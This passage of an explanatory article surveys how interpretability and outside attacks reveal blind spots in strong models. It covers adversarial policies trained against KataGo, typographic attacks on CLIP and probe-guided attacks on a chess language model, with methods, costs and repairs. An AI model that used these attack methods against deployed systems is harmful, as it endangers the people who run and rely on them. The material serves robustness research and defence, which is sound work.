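# Finding a Strong Model's Blind Spots from Its Internals Before Attackers Do

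## What a blind spot is and how it might be seen from inside

A neural network can play a game or answer questions at an expert level and still fail on inputs that were rare in its training. People usually discover such failures from outside, by trying inputs until the network gets something badly wrong. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a network between input and output, and part of its appeal is that it might reveal these weaknesses before an attacker finds them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. The search for weaknesses is a fairly testable part of that question, since anyone who suspects a weakness can try it on the model.

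A well-documented example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a group with no liberties comes off the board. KataGo, an open-source program, plays Go far better than any human professional.

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the website of a project that trained a program solely to beat KataGo, records one of their games. KataGo played white and examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make it superhuman. At move 268 it estimated its chance of winning at 99%. At move 272 the estimate was below 1%, and on move 273 the opponent captured a large group of stones that formed a closed loop. KataGo lost by 140.5 points. The estimate had already dropped below 1% at moves 250 and 266 and recovered each time. *Adversarial Policies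 Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that the estimate more typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

In another of the project's games, Kellin Pelrine, the team's expert player, judged that KataGo could have saved its group at any time before move 189, with moves that a person who had played for a few months might find.

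A blind spot is a class of inputs on which an otherwise strong model fails badly and consistently, not a single blunder in an odd position. KataGo, for example, misjudges large circular groups in game after game. A blind spot is exploitable if an opponent can deliberately steer the model into it. Circular groups are very rare in ordinary play, but an opponent can usually get KataGo to build one. Wang and colleagues mention a contrasting flaw that other researchers had found: adding two well-chosen moves to the board makes KataGo play poorly when it searches very little. That flaw hardly matters in a real game, because an attacker who could dictate moves would have easier ways to win.

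### Inside a game engine and a language model

In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) compare the two halves of an engine like KataGo to intuition and simulation. The intuition half consists of a policy network, which assigns each possible move a probability of being good, and a value network, which estimates who will win from the current position. The two normally share their earlier layers, so researchers also call them the policy head and value head of a single neural network.

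The simulation is a tree search. Again and again, the engine walks down a tree of possible continuations, adds one new position at the end of the walk, gets the value network's estimate for it, and passes that estimate back up the path. The number of positions the search examines before each move is its visits. In the standard form of this search, the walk at each step takes the move *a* with the highest value of

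*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

where *Q*(*a*) is the average win estimate found so far beyond that move, *P*(*a*) is the policy network's probability for it, *N* counts the visits to the position, *n*(*a*) counts those that went on to *a*, and *c* is a constant. The second term pulls the search towards moves that the policy network rates highly and that the search has hardly tried.

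Errors in either the policy network or the value network can cause a blind spot. If the policy network assigns almost no probability to the one move that would save a group, the search rarely examines that move. If the value network scores a doomed position as won, the search detects no danger. Searching more positions helps, but not enough. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo still lost 72% of its games against the specially trained opponent when it searched ten million positions per move.

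Such a gap can last because of how the engine is trained. The engine plays against itself. Its policy network learns to match the moves that the search prefers, and its value network learns to predict the results. Training corrects the mistakes that appear in these games. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to find the easy exploits, which leaves those in positions the engine rarely reaches on its own.

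A language model has no such search built in. It cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists. In each layer, several units called attention heads move information from one token's list to another's, a small network transforms each list separately, and the layer adds the results to the existing lists. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

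Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They change with every input, while the weights, which determine how each layer computes, stay fixed after training. The weights and activations together make up the model's internals. A Go network also has both, with a set of activations for each point on the board.

### Ways of reading internals

Nobody can look at a million activations and see a weakness. Researchers use a handful of tools to get something readable out of them.

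A concept probe is a small model that learns to recover a named property from a network's activations. To build one for king safety in chess, a researcher records activations at one layer on thousands of positions, labels each position safe or unsafe, and fits a simple classifier. If the classifier also does well on new positions, the information is present at that layer. This doesn't show that the network uses the information, and Barez and colleagues caution that researchers need to think carefully about what its presence implies.

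The logit lens applies a model's final readout step to an intermediate layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. It might show a chess network favouring a winning sacrifice halfway through and a routine recapture at the end.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and this makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder tries to pull those things apart. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a list of activations *x* as

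*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

where *b* is a fixed offset, the directions *d* are the same for every input, and the strengths *f* vary. Training penalises the use of many non-zero strengths at once, so that only a few features are active on any input. With luck, each feature then corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as passages about tax law.

To establish which activations matter for the output, researchers have to interfere with them, not just observe them. One way is ablation, which means switching off a component to see what depends on it. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, makes mistakes when a picture contains misleading writing. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) reports that switching off particular attention heads raised the model's robustness to such pictures by up to 19.6%.

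Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the result. *What can activation patching tell us about adversarial examples*, a student paper from Stanford, applies it to images slightly altered to fool the classifier GoogLeNet. Patching single neurons could restore the right answer, but which neurons to patch depended on both the true class and the attacker's target class. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to change what the model does. For instance, adding the average difference between activations on polite and rude text can make a language model's replies more polite.

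Researchers call a set of components a circuit when such experiments show that the components carry out a particular computation together. A standard example in language models is a pair of attention heads that continues repeated phrases. The earlier head records which token came before each token, and the later head uses that record to predict the next one.

How much of this a person can do depends on their access to the model. Black-box access covers only the model's final behaviour, such as the move an engine plays. Grey-box access adds the network's outputs on any input the person chooses, including boards that no game would produce. White-box access adds the weights and activations, which the tools above require. Wang and colleagues trained their opponent with grey-box access, which anyone who can run a copy of the engine has. A developer always has white-box access to its own model,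 and everyone else has it too if the developer publishes the weights.

### What counts as finding a weakness from inside

A claim that researchers "found" a weakness in a model's internals can mean different things, depending on what they knew beforehand.

In the most demanding sense, seeing a blind spot from inside means using the model's internals to predict a weakness before any attack or observed failure has pointed to it, and then confirming it in the model's behaviour. For KataGo, this would have meant studying the network, predicting that it would misjudge large circular groups, and setting up a board to prove it. Instead, a trained opponent found the weakness by playing.

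A derived prediction starts from a known failure. Researchers work out why it happens, infer that the model should also fail on another kind of input, and find that it does. An after-the-fact explanation accounts for a known weakness without predicting a new one.

After-the-fact explanations may be entirely correct and can help with repairs, but they are weak evidence that inspection could have come first, because researchers already knew from the attack what to look for. Anyone who knows about circular groups can build two boards that differ by a single stone, one with a closed loop and one without, and look for activations that differ between them. If a layer has 500 channels and the researcher notes any difference large enough that only one channel in a hundred would show it by chance, about five channels will stand out even if none of them has anything to do with loops. Careful controls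 can deal with these false positives, but the researcher still needs a reason to compare those two boards rather than any other pair.

An inspection that starts from a known failure also doesn't show how many false alarms it would have raised by flagging other odd patterns where the engine plays well. Someone who predicts failures in advance has to count those false alarms, because each wrong guess uses up a test. A derived prediction can at least be proved wrong, because the new failure might not appear.

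A researcher may correctly predict a failure well before anyone else does, but that doesn't mean an opponent can bring it about. Nor is a prediction worth months of a team's work if an outside attack finds the same weakness over a weekend. A fair comparison weighs the computing, labour and access the prediction required against what an attack would have needed.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers looked inside neural networks for years before they looked for weaknesses there. By 2014 they were producing pictures of what each layer of an image classifier responds to, with edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the later ones. In 2019, OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* suggested that people could use such pictures to discover unanticipated problems in an image classifier, and even to modify images to fool it.

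*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) describes the research behind that announcement. The team studied InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which had won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2014. They ran one million training images through it and recorded the activations at one random patch of each image. An algorithm then arranged the records on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The team divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated a picture that would produce roughly those average activations. They also estimated which classes each average pushed the network towards. To compare two classes, they sorted the pictures by how much each favoured one class over the other.

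Comparing "snorkel" with "scuba diver" revealed a round, shiny, metallic feature on the scuba side that apparently detected air tanks. The network also used it to recognise steam locomotives. Comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark" revealed a feature that responded to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, and equally to the red stitching on a baseball. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's top answer to "great white shark", and a larger ball changed it to "baseball". Adding noodles to a picture of a frying pan pushed the answer towards "wok", though less strongly.

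Carter and colleagues then tried sets of ten such patches on 1,000 images of the class in question. The patches switched the answer to the intended class in about two out of five images, and in about half when the testers picked the best corner and size. They also tested patches of random noise to control for the effect of covering part of the picture.

This is an advance prediction by the definition above, because the researchers report that the method revealed the patches "before we knew to look for them". An atlas took only several minutes to several hours to compute, plus the time people spent looking at it. But they tested a single model, not every comparison yielded a patch, and some of the suggestive pictures had no effect. Stickers that a computer optimises to fool a classifier, with no human insight into its features, worked far more reliably.

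An atlas also shows only the activations that its sample of images produces, which is a more serious limitation for finding blind spots. It could still reveal the baseball trick because stitching and shark teeth are both common in the training images, and only the combination of whale and baseball is strange. An atlas built from normal Go games would contain very few large circular groups, so it might well show nothing about the positions where KataGo is weakest.

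Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used short logical formulas in place of a map. For each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes, they searched for the combination of labelled concepts that best matched where the unit was most active. They scored a match by dividing the area where the unit is active and the concept is present by the area where either is true. An earlier method had labelled one unit "bullring". With longer formulas, the unit turned out to respond to sports fields in general, except football fields, and its score rose from 0.05 to 0.17.

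These units feed directly into the final classification, so the weight between a unit and a class shows whether the unit makes that answer more or less likely. Knowing the weights and what each unit responds to, one can design an attack before testing any images. One unit responded to vertical rails, which cradles, buses and fire escapes all have in some form. Pasting a cradle into a street scene could change the answer to "fire escape", and pasting an igloo into a corridor produced "clean room". The igloo worked fairly reliably across sizes and positions, but the cradle was less reliable. Mu and Andreas call these examples crude, which seems right. The formulas describing the units were also imprecise. With up to ten concepts each, their average match was 0.099 out of a maximum of 1, so most of what the units did remained unexplained.

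Their other experiment comes closer to locating a blind spot. It used a language model that judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Several of the model's units tracked shallow cues, such as the word "sleeping" in the second sentence or a large overlap in wording between the two. The better a simple formula described a unit, the less accurate the model was on the inputs that activated it (a correlation of −0.60), so an easily described unit was a warning sign in this model. In the scene classifier, the correlation was positive, at 0.31. Other researchers had already reported the language model's shortcuts, so the experiment largely explains them after the fact, though it also shows where in the network they are.

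The best-known early case is CLIP, which learned by matching images with text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons that respond to one idea in several forms, including photographs, drawings and written words. A finance neuron, described in OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs. This suggested that dollar signs printed over a photograph of a dog would make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank, and they did.

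The team printed a short text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 test images, altering about 7 to 8% of the pixels, and counted how often the model's top prediction was the intended wrong class. They chose some of the texts by searching for neurons that seemed sensitive to writing. They found others by brute force, testing short class names to see which worked as attacks.

| Intended wrong class | Printed text | How the team chose the text | Success rate |
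|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | Reading neurons | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | Searching class names | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | Reading neurons | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | Reading neurons | 36.4% |

In Goh and colleagues' results, brute-force search produced a stronger attack than two of the three found by reading neurons. But reading neurons widened the range of attacks, because a search through class names would not have included "meow" or dollar signs.

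According to the article's contribution notes, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that it was learning to read, and proposed written attacks once it was clear that CLIP used text to classify images. People therefore suspected the general weakness before anyone identified the finance neuron, which somewhat weakens any claim that the neuron revealed it. The individual attack texts come closest to being predictions derived from the model's internals.

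An attacker can exploit a blind spot without any access to the network. A handwritten label on an apple can be enough to fool CLIP. Reading neurons one at a time also leaves gaps. CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI looked for a San Francisco neuron and could not find one.

Later work has automated parts of this procedure. In work presented in 2025, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt describe what a CLIP neuron contributes to the output through later attention heads as a combination of a few text descriptions. They then use the descriptions to generate misleading images automatically, a step that previously needed a person to look at pictures and think of a baseball. Other researchers have set up contests to see which interpretability tools best recover flaws planted in image classifiers. The work on switching off attention heads in CLIP put an after-the-fact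 explanation to practical use. It appeared four years after the attack with written labels, when everybody knew which failure to trace.

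## Attacks from outside: what they found in game engines and what they cost

Outside attacks exposed two serious blind spots in the Go engine KataGo before anyone had looked for either in its activations. Any inspection of the network has to use fewer resources than these attacks did and find blind spots they missed.

### Training an opponent against a fixed engine

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's network and trained a much smaller one to beat it. The new network played all its training games against KataGo, not against itself. It learned only from the positions where it was to move, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. Its weights started out random, and a random network loses almost every game against a strong engine. It could still learn something from these losses, because KataGo's training method also has a network predict details such as who will own each point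 of the board.

The opponent also used a tree search, but it couldn't assume, as an engine that trains against itself can, that the other side picks moves the way it does. Whenever its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it ran KataGo's network on that position and drew a move from the resulting probabilities. On its own turns it used its own network and the usual search formula. If KataGo's policy network gives a 70% probability to ignoring a certain threat, for example, about 70% of the continuations that the opponent examines from there contain the mistake. The search therefore shifts towards positions where KataGo's mistakes do it serious damage.

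Drawing moves this way treats KataGo as if it did not search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of these points. This version predicts KataGo's moves better when KataGo searches, but it multiplies the compute needed by the number of visits KataGo uses, so they used it mostly for tests.

They also needed a curriculum, because an opponent that always loses has little to learn from. KataGo's developers publish the networks from every stage of its training. The team started with an early, weak network and moved to a stronger one each time the opponent's win rate passed a threshold, at first 50% and later 75%. Once the opponent could beat the strongest network playing without search, they let KataGo search and kept doubling the number of visits per move until it reached 131,072.

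The attack relied on grey-box access throughout because it needed the network's outputs on an enormous number of positions, most of which existed only inside the opponent's search. It also needed KataGo to stay unchanged from start to finish, as a downloaded copy does.

### The pass attack

The first weakness took little compute to find. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree which stones could not have escaped capture and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules KataGo trained on, these stones stay on the board unless the group around them is provably safe, and an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player. The opponent secured one corner and left a few stones scattered through the large area that KataGo dominated. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the opponent then passed too and won on the count.

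This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training took 20.4 GPU-days (days of running one processor) on V100s, which are data-centre chips from 2017. That is 0.13% of Wang and colleagues' estimate for training KataGo itself. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points one move before losing by 86.

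A little search removes the problem. With eight visits per move, KataGo lost only 15% of games to the same opponent, and with 32 it was safe, so the flaw would not have affected anyone using KataGo normally. The team then added a rule forbidding KataGo from passing until a pass can no longer change the result. The opponent lost all 1,600 games against the patched version, which confirmed that it had won earlier because of passing. But the patch made KataGo play badly in some positions where both players should leave a shared area alone because whoever plays there first loses stones. Unable to pass, the patched KataGo played there.

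### The circular-group attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched engine, and this time the opponent learned to capture circular groups. At first it won by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, usually not circular ones, but that method almost never beat a KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move. The circular attack emerged later and needed still more training to work against a searching engine.

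The whole run took 2,223 GPU-days, equivalent to six years on a single V100 or about three weeks on a hundred of them. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later gave a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, which lowers the share to 10%. Not all of the run was needed to beat the patched engine at 4,096 visits. The opponent won 65% of games after 750 GPU-days and 94% after 1,206.

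The finished opponent beat the unpatched KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and in 82% of 50 games when it used a million. The opponent still won 72% of games against KataGo at ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The team's Go expert picked out five positions where KataGo, playing with a million visits, had its last chance to save a game it went on to lose. Given a billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. In easier positions, taken from games against a less trained opponent, half a million visits were enough for it to find a winning move in eight cases out of ten.

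The opponent is still not good at Go. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ended up with a novice's ranking, and a self-described novice on the team beat it. Its wins are therefore evidence of a particular weakness in KataGo rather than of greater overall skill.

Only the transfer tests were black-box. Without further training, the opponent won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs whose outputs it had never seen. The low rates reflect the opponent's limits more than the targets' robustness. An experienced Go player, commenting under the article by Gleave and colleagues, argues that the opponent had memorised particular sequences for setting up the loop, and that the other programs misjudge the same final positions just as badly.

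Human play supports this. Pelrine, the team's expert, studied the game records and then attacked without computer help. Pelrine built a small group for the engine to surround, then encircled the engine's surrounding group from outside, making its capture certain before the engine responded to the danger. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games this way against the strongest KataGo program then available on the public server KGS. Theattack also worked when the program started with nine extra stones, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone, and it beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Finding the weakness took thousands of GPU-days, but once someone had described it, a strong amateur could exploit it without access to the target.

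According to Wang and colleagues, Timbers and others used similar methods at about the same time to train an opponent against a private copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's engine. The opponent won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. People had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either of its weaknesses before.

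### Repairs and renewed attacks

In December 2022 David Wu, KataGo's main developer, began repairing the circular-group weakness. Wu spent several hours selecting positions from the attack games and adding contrasting examples, such as the same group with a different number of liberties. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from these positions. By May 2023 the original opponent won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 against KataGo with search.

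The repair stopped working once Wang and colleagues trained that opponent further. After another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000. It still captured circular groups, but now on the side of the board instead of in a corner. Each percentage point also took more training than before, and the team roughly extrapolated that reaching 90% would have taken about 10,000 GPU-days.

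Tseng and colleagues, some of whom were on the original team, continued the attacks against later networks. The table lists the main attacks from both papers. Its last column includes only the new training for each attack, not the training of earlier opponents it built on.

| Attack | KataGo network | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | New training (V100 GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | June 2022 | No search | 99.9% | 20 |
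| Circular group | June 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% | 2,223 |
| Circular group, retrained | May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 1,155 |
| Gift | December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 1,697 |
| Circular group, retrained | December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 1,098 |
| Larger circular group | May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 293 |

Unlike the other attacks, the gift attack doesn't involve loops. KataGo needlessly offers two stones for capture and then needs to take one back. But Go forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, and the opponent sets up the position so that this rule blocks the recapture and one of the opponent's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under the rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the offer would have gained KataGo nothing.

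Tseng and colleagues found this attack by restarting from an early stage of the original opponent, before it had settled on circular groups, to encourage exploration. The attack quickly becomes less effective once KataGo searches more than about a thousand positions. Pelrine could reproduce it against KataGo at one visit but failed at 256 and 512. Wu later found that older networks misjudged the same kind of position, so the weakness had probably existed for some time before anyone attacked it.

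Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newest circular attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the circular attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Then 293 GPU-days of new training produced an opponent that built larger, oblong loops and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. This training needed so little compute because it started from an earlier opponent that had taken 3,378 GPU-days to train. An attacker who has downloaded the earlier opponent doesn't have to repeat that work. Pelrine successfully copied the new attack on the third attempt.

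Tseng and colleagues also tried a much heavier defence than hand-picked positions. They trained KataGo against the original opponent until it stopped improving, retrained the opponent against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each defensive round, 18% of the games were against the latest opponent and the rest were ordinary self-play. The final network beat every opponent it had met, losing only a few per cent of games. It also became a somewhat worse Go player, losing about two in three games to the network it started from, though it was still superhuman.

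A ninth round of attack then beat this network in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Counting all the training it built on, the attacker had used 26% as much compute as its target. Over the nine rounds, the defensive training took 282 GPU-days and the attacks took 5,114, about eighteen times as much. Training a network to resist a known attack takes little compute, but producing enough different attacks to train on takes more than defenders have. A human who could beat one of these opponents could almost certainly beat them all, while the networks had to learn each round's variation more or less separately. Changing the network's architecture didn't remove the weakness either.

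It is uncertain how today's KataGo would fare against such attacks. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked was from May 2024. They left out a larger design that KataGo began to release that month, because running it would have taken more engineering. KataGo has since adopted a transformer design, the architecture behind large language models. In *Transformers are here*, AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says the new network analyzes significantly better and misreads complicated fights less often. Those are gains in ordinary positions. KataGo's earlier networks also kept getting stronger in ordinary play while new opponents kept beating them, so greater strength alone is weak evidence that the problem has gone.

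### Cheaper ways to search from outside

Some outside tests need far less than thousands of GPU-days. Wang and colleagues tried several opponents that involve no training, including one that plays random legal moves as near to the edge of the board as it can. Against the June 2022 network without search, it won 45% of games when KataGo played black. An older KataGo network without search lost every game to this opponent and to another that plays random moves anywhere. Almost all of these wins disappear under the rule against early passing, and the opponents also stop being a threat once KataGo searches four positions per move. These tests could therefore have revealed the passing flaw with almost no compute, although the team designed the opponents after watching the trained one.

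People can also build a difficult board by hand. Wang and colleagues describe one in which black wins by following a rule that a beginner could apply: if white plays between two of black's separated groups, connect them at once, and otherwise connect any other two. KataGo, playing both sides, loses as black 40% of the time, probably because black must follow the rule without error for many moves. No sensible opponent would ever reach this board, so it is evidence of a blind spot but not that anyone can exploit it.

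A consistency check is more systematic. It compares an engine's estimates for two positions that must have the same value, so it works even when nobody can say for certain what a superhuman engine's estimate should be. For example, rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change who is winning. If *V* is the engine's estimate, *x* a position and *g* any of the eight rotations and reflections of a square, then *V*(*g*(*x*)) should equal *V*(*x*). A large difference means that at least one of the two estimates is wrong. The test needs only the engine's outputs and two evaluations per position.

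Fluri and colleagues applied this idea to chess in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), and found that a strong engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) extends it to language models, using rotated or mirrored chess positions. A left-right mirror image has the same value as the original only if neither side can still castle, and a quarter turn is valid only if there are no pawns on the board, because pawns move in one direction.

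Such a check probably would not have caught the circular-group weakness in this form. KataGo misjudges these groups in different parts of the board, so it would most likely give the same wrong answer for a position and its mirror image. A check aimed at loops would have worked. Wang and colleagues later built pairs of boards that differ only in the colour of one or two stones. The change completes or breaks a loop but leaves the best moves, the fate of every group and, to within a point, the score unchanged. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two boards of a pair very differently. This comparison takes very little compute and doesn't require the weights, but it too depended on already knowing about loops.

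An automated search can take fairly little compute even when nobody suspects a particular weakness. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts the attack on KataGo with MADRID, which doesn't train an opponent. MADRID uses quality-diversity search, which keeps a varied collection of the most damaging situations found so far and alters them to look for worse ones. The method doesn't depend on how the agent works inside, but an attacker may not be able to exploit the situations it finds.

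A chess example from February 2026 sets an attack through outputs beside one through internals. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) concerns networks that learn to continue lists of chess moves, and the attacker tries to make them produce an illegal move while playing only legal ones. For each legal move *a*, the first attack computes

score(*a*) = the largest *M*(*b* | game so far, *a*) over all illegal replies *b*

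where *M* is the probability that the network assigns to a reply, and plays the move with the highest score. This is grey-box and requires no training. The second attack uses a concept probe that reads the board from the network's activations, and picks the legal move after which the probe's reading is most wrong. It rests on the assumption that the network uses this internal board to choose its reply, so that corrupting the board would corrupt the move. The paper also includes random legal moves as a baseline, which any attack ought to beat before anyone credits it with having found something.

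### What winning games leaves unexplained

A win rate doesn't show why the network failed. Experiments on behaviour can narrow down the reason, as when an opponent that had almost always won lost every game once early passing was banned. But these experiments only deal with moves and positions. Wu, KataGo's developer, had a hypothesis about how the network might miscount a loop's liberties, and more wins could not have confirmed it. People even have to judge whether two attacks exploit the same weakness by looking at boards. One opponent that beat the network from the nine-round defence left many of its own stones open to immediate capture, and a reader of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the non-profit FAR.AI, wondered whether this was a different kind of failure. Wu replied that it was still an attack on a circular group.

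Attacks are also a poor guide to how many weaknesses remain. Tseng and colleagues define one kind of robustness as the least compute needed to train an opponent that wins at a chosen rate. A successful attack gives an upper bound on that amount, but a failed attack doesn't give a lower bound, because a different starting point or training schedule might have succeeded. In their results, two new opponents trained against the network from the nine-round defence won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, and their progress had stalled. Anyone who had run only those two attacks might have judged the network safe at 4,096 visits, but a third opponent won 59% of games at that setting.

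Slow progress does not reveal much either. The original opponent made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then improved abruptly. Another run, which started from a copy of KataGo's own network, showed no improvement for 50 million training steps, and the researchers then gave up on it.

Most of the attacks that worked reliably after the first repair were circular again. One possible explanation is that KataGo has few other weaknesses of comparable size. Another is that training tends to return to the weakness earlier opponents found, since most later opponents were trained starting from the earlier ones' weights. The gift attack came from one of the runs that started from an earlier checkpoint.

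## Go networks: examining the circular-group weakness after it was exploited

The attacks on KataGo showed that it misjudges large circular groups, but not what in the network causes the mistake or whether anyone could have found it by examining the network beforehand. Go programmers had already known for years that neural networks misjudge patterns that stretch across the board.

### What programmers already knew

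In a ladder, often the first tactic a beginner learns, one player threatens to capture a stone, its owner extends it in the only way available, and the attacker repeats the threat one step further along the diagonal. The chase can last dozens of moves, and the attacker captures the whole chain if it reaches the edge of the board. If the chain instead runs into another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, the defender escapes and the attacker usually ends up in a terrible position.

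Neither player has much choice along the way, so people find ladders fairly easy to read. But Wang and colleagues report that many engines misjudge them even when searching thousands of positions per move. Wu, KataGo's developer, says this is because the network has to recognize that a stone far away across empty board is relevant. Search is an inefficient fix because an engine that works out a ladder in one line of play has to work it out again in every other line.

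DeepMind's original AlphaGo had two input features for ladders. According to a contributor to MikeKyle's forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, DeepMind dropped them from AlphaGo Zero to show that a program could play at the top level without hand-made features. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which reproduced DeepMind's work, also left them out.

Engines also sometimes missed that a large group was about to run out of liberties. In *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?* (2019), a player described a game in which Leela Zero put its chance of winning as high as 90% while failing to see that filling one of its own liberties was dangerous. Letting it search 10,000 positions made no difference. Wu found that networks could count the liberties of small groups but had trouble with large, sprawling ones.

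Wu gave KataGo hand-coded inputs for both problems. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) reports that game-specific inputs significantly improve learning. With liberty counts as an input, KataGo's blind spots about liberty shortages disappeared, as far as Wu could tell. The ladder input made KataGo weaker in the rare positions where a player should chase a ladder that doesn't work, because it stopped examining the chase.

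Neither input fully solved the problem. A player reported in *KataGo Ladder Blindness* (2021) that recent KataGo networks played into a failing ladder despite heavy search, although an earlier network had handled the same position without trouble. Before the opponent Wang and colleagues trained discovered the circular-group weakness, it was already capturing large groups with few liberties from KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues also point out that a programmer can only hard-code a fix for a known flaw.

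Someone knew about the circular-group weakness before it was exploited. Wu, who posts on the Go forum Life in 19x19 as lightvector, wrote in RobertJasiek's thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that it was "first found, in like 2020 or 2021", without naming the finder. Wu then tried such positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, as far as Wu could remember, MiniGo, another open-source engine. All of them made the same misjudgement. In another thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu called the positions two-headed dragons, an existing Go term for this kind of group, and said engines were known to misjudge them frequently, "just like ladders".

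Wu gave these dates from memory, after the attack had become public. If they are right, people saw the blind spot at least a year before Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit it. Wang and colleagues say they were unaware of it at the time, and that nobody knew an opponent could exploit it consistently. They therefore rediscovered the blind spot and were the first to show that it was exploitable. There is no record of anyone reading activations to make either discovery. Wu describes how the engines evaluated positions, which anyone with a copy of the program can check.

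### How Leela Zero reads ladders

A study of a related weakness gives some idea of what an inspection might have achieved. In early 2023, Haoxing Du, then an intern at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined how Leela Zero evaluates ladders. Du chose Leela Zero over KataGo because KataGo's ladder input already contains the answer. Leela Zero receives only the board positions from the last eight turns and whose move it is, so it must compute ladders itself.

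The largest Leela Zero network has 40 layers with 256 channels each. A channel is a grid of activations, with one activation for each point on the board. Each layer adds its results to those of the layer before, much as in a language model. Du found that, because of this, what the network computes about a point mostly stays at that point's position in the grid, and many channels keep the same role through much of the network. Du applied the logit lens to two example boards and could pick out the network's eventual favourite moves at layer 10, but the full output did not look much like the final one until after layer 30.

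Du also made a small prediction from the weights alone. The last step of the policy network computes a score for passing mainly from the top row of one internal grid. A second grid contributes slightly, and its third row from the bottom counts more than its other rows. Du reasoned that attractive moves in that row of the board should make Leela Zero more likely to pass, and tested this on one artificial position in four equivalent orientations. The probability of passing was two to three times as high in the orientation predicted from the weights as in the others.

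This result follows the order an advance prediction requires, because the weights were examined before the board was tested. The consistency check described earlier, which compares rotated boards, could have exposed the same asymmetry, but it doesn't show which boards to rotate. However, a slightly higher chance of passing on an artificial board is a quirk rather than a blind spot, since an opponent could hardly exploit it.

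For ladders, Du built 50 pairs of boards. One board in each pair had a ladder that worked, and the other had an extra stone that broke it. On average, the policy network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 40% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then patched activations from the board with a breaker into the network's run on the board without one, and measured

effect = (log *p*(patched) − log *p*(no breaker)) / (log *p*(breaker) − log *p*(no breaker))

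where *p* is the probability of the ladder move. An effect of 0 means that the copied activations made no difference. At 100%, the network treats the board as if the breaker were there.

Copying a single channel, number 118, in the first five layers changed only 1,805 activations but had an effect of 79.9%, which corresponds to a fall from about 40% to about 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. Information in this network can travel at most two points across the board per layer, and channel 118 responded to the breaker almost as early as this limit allows.

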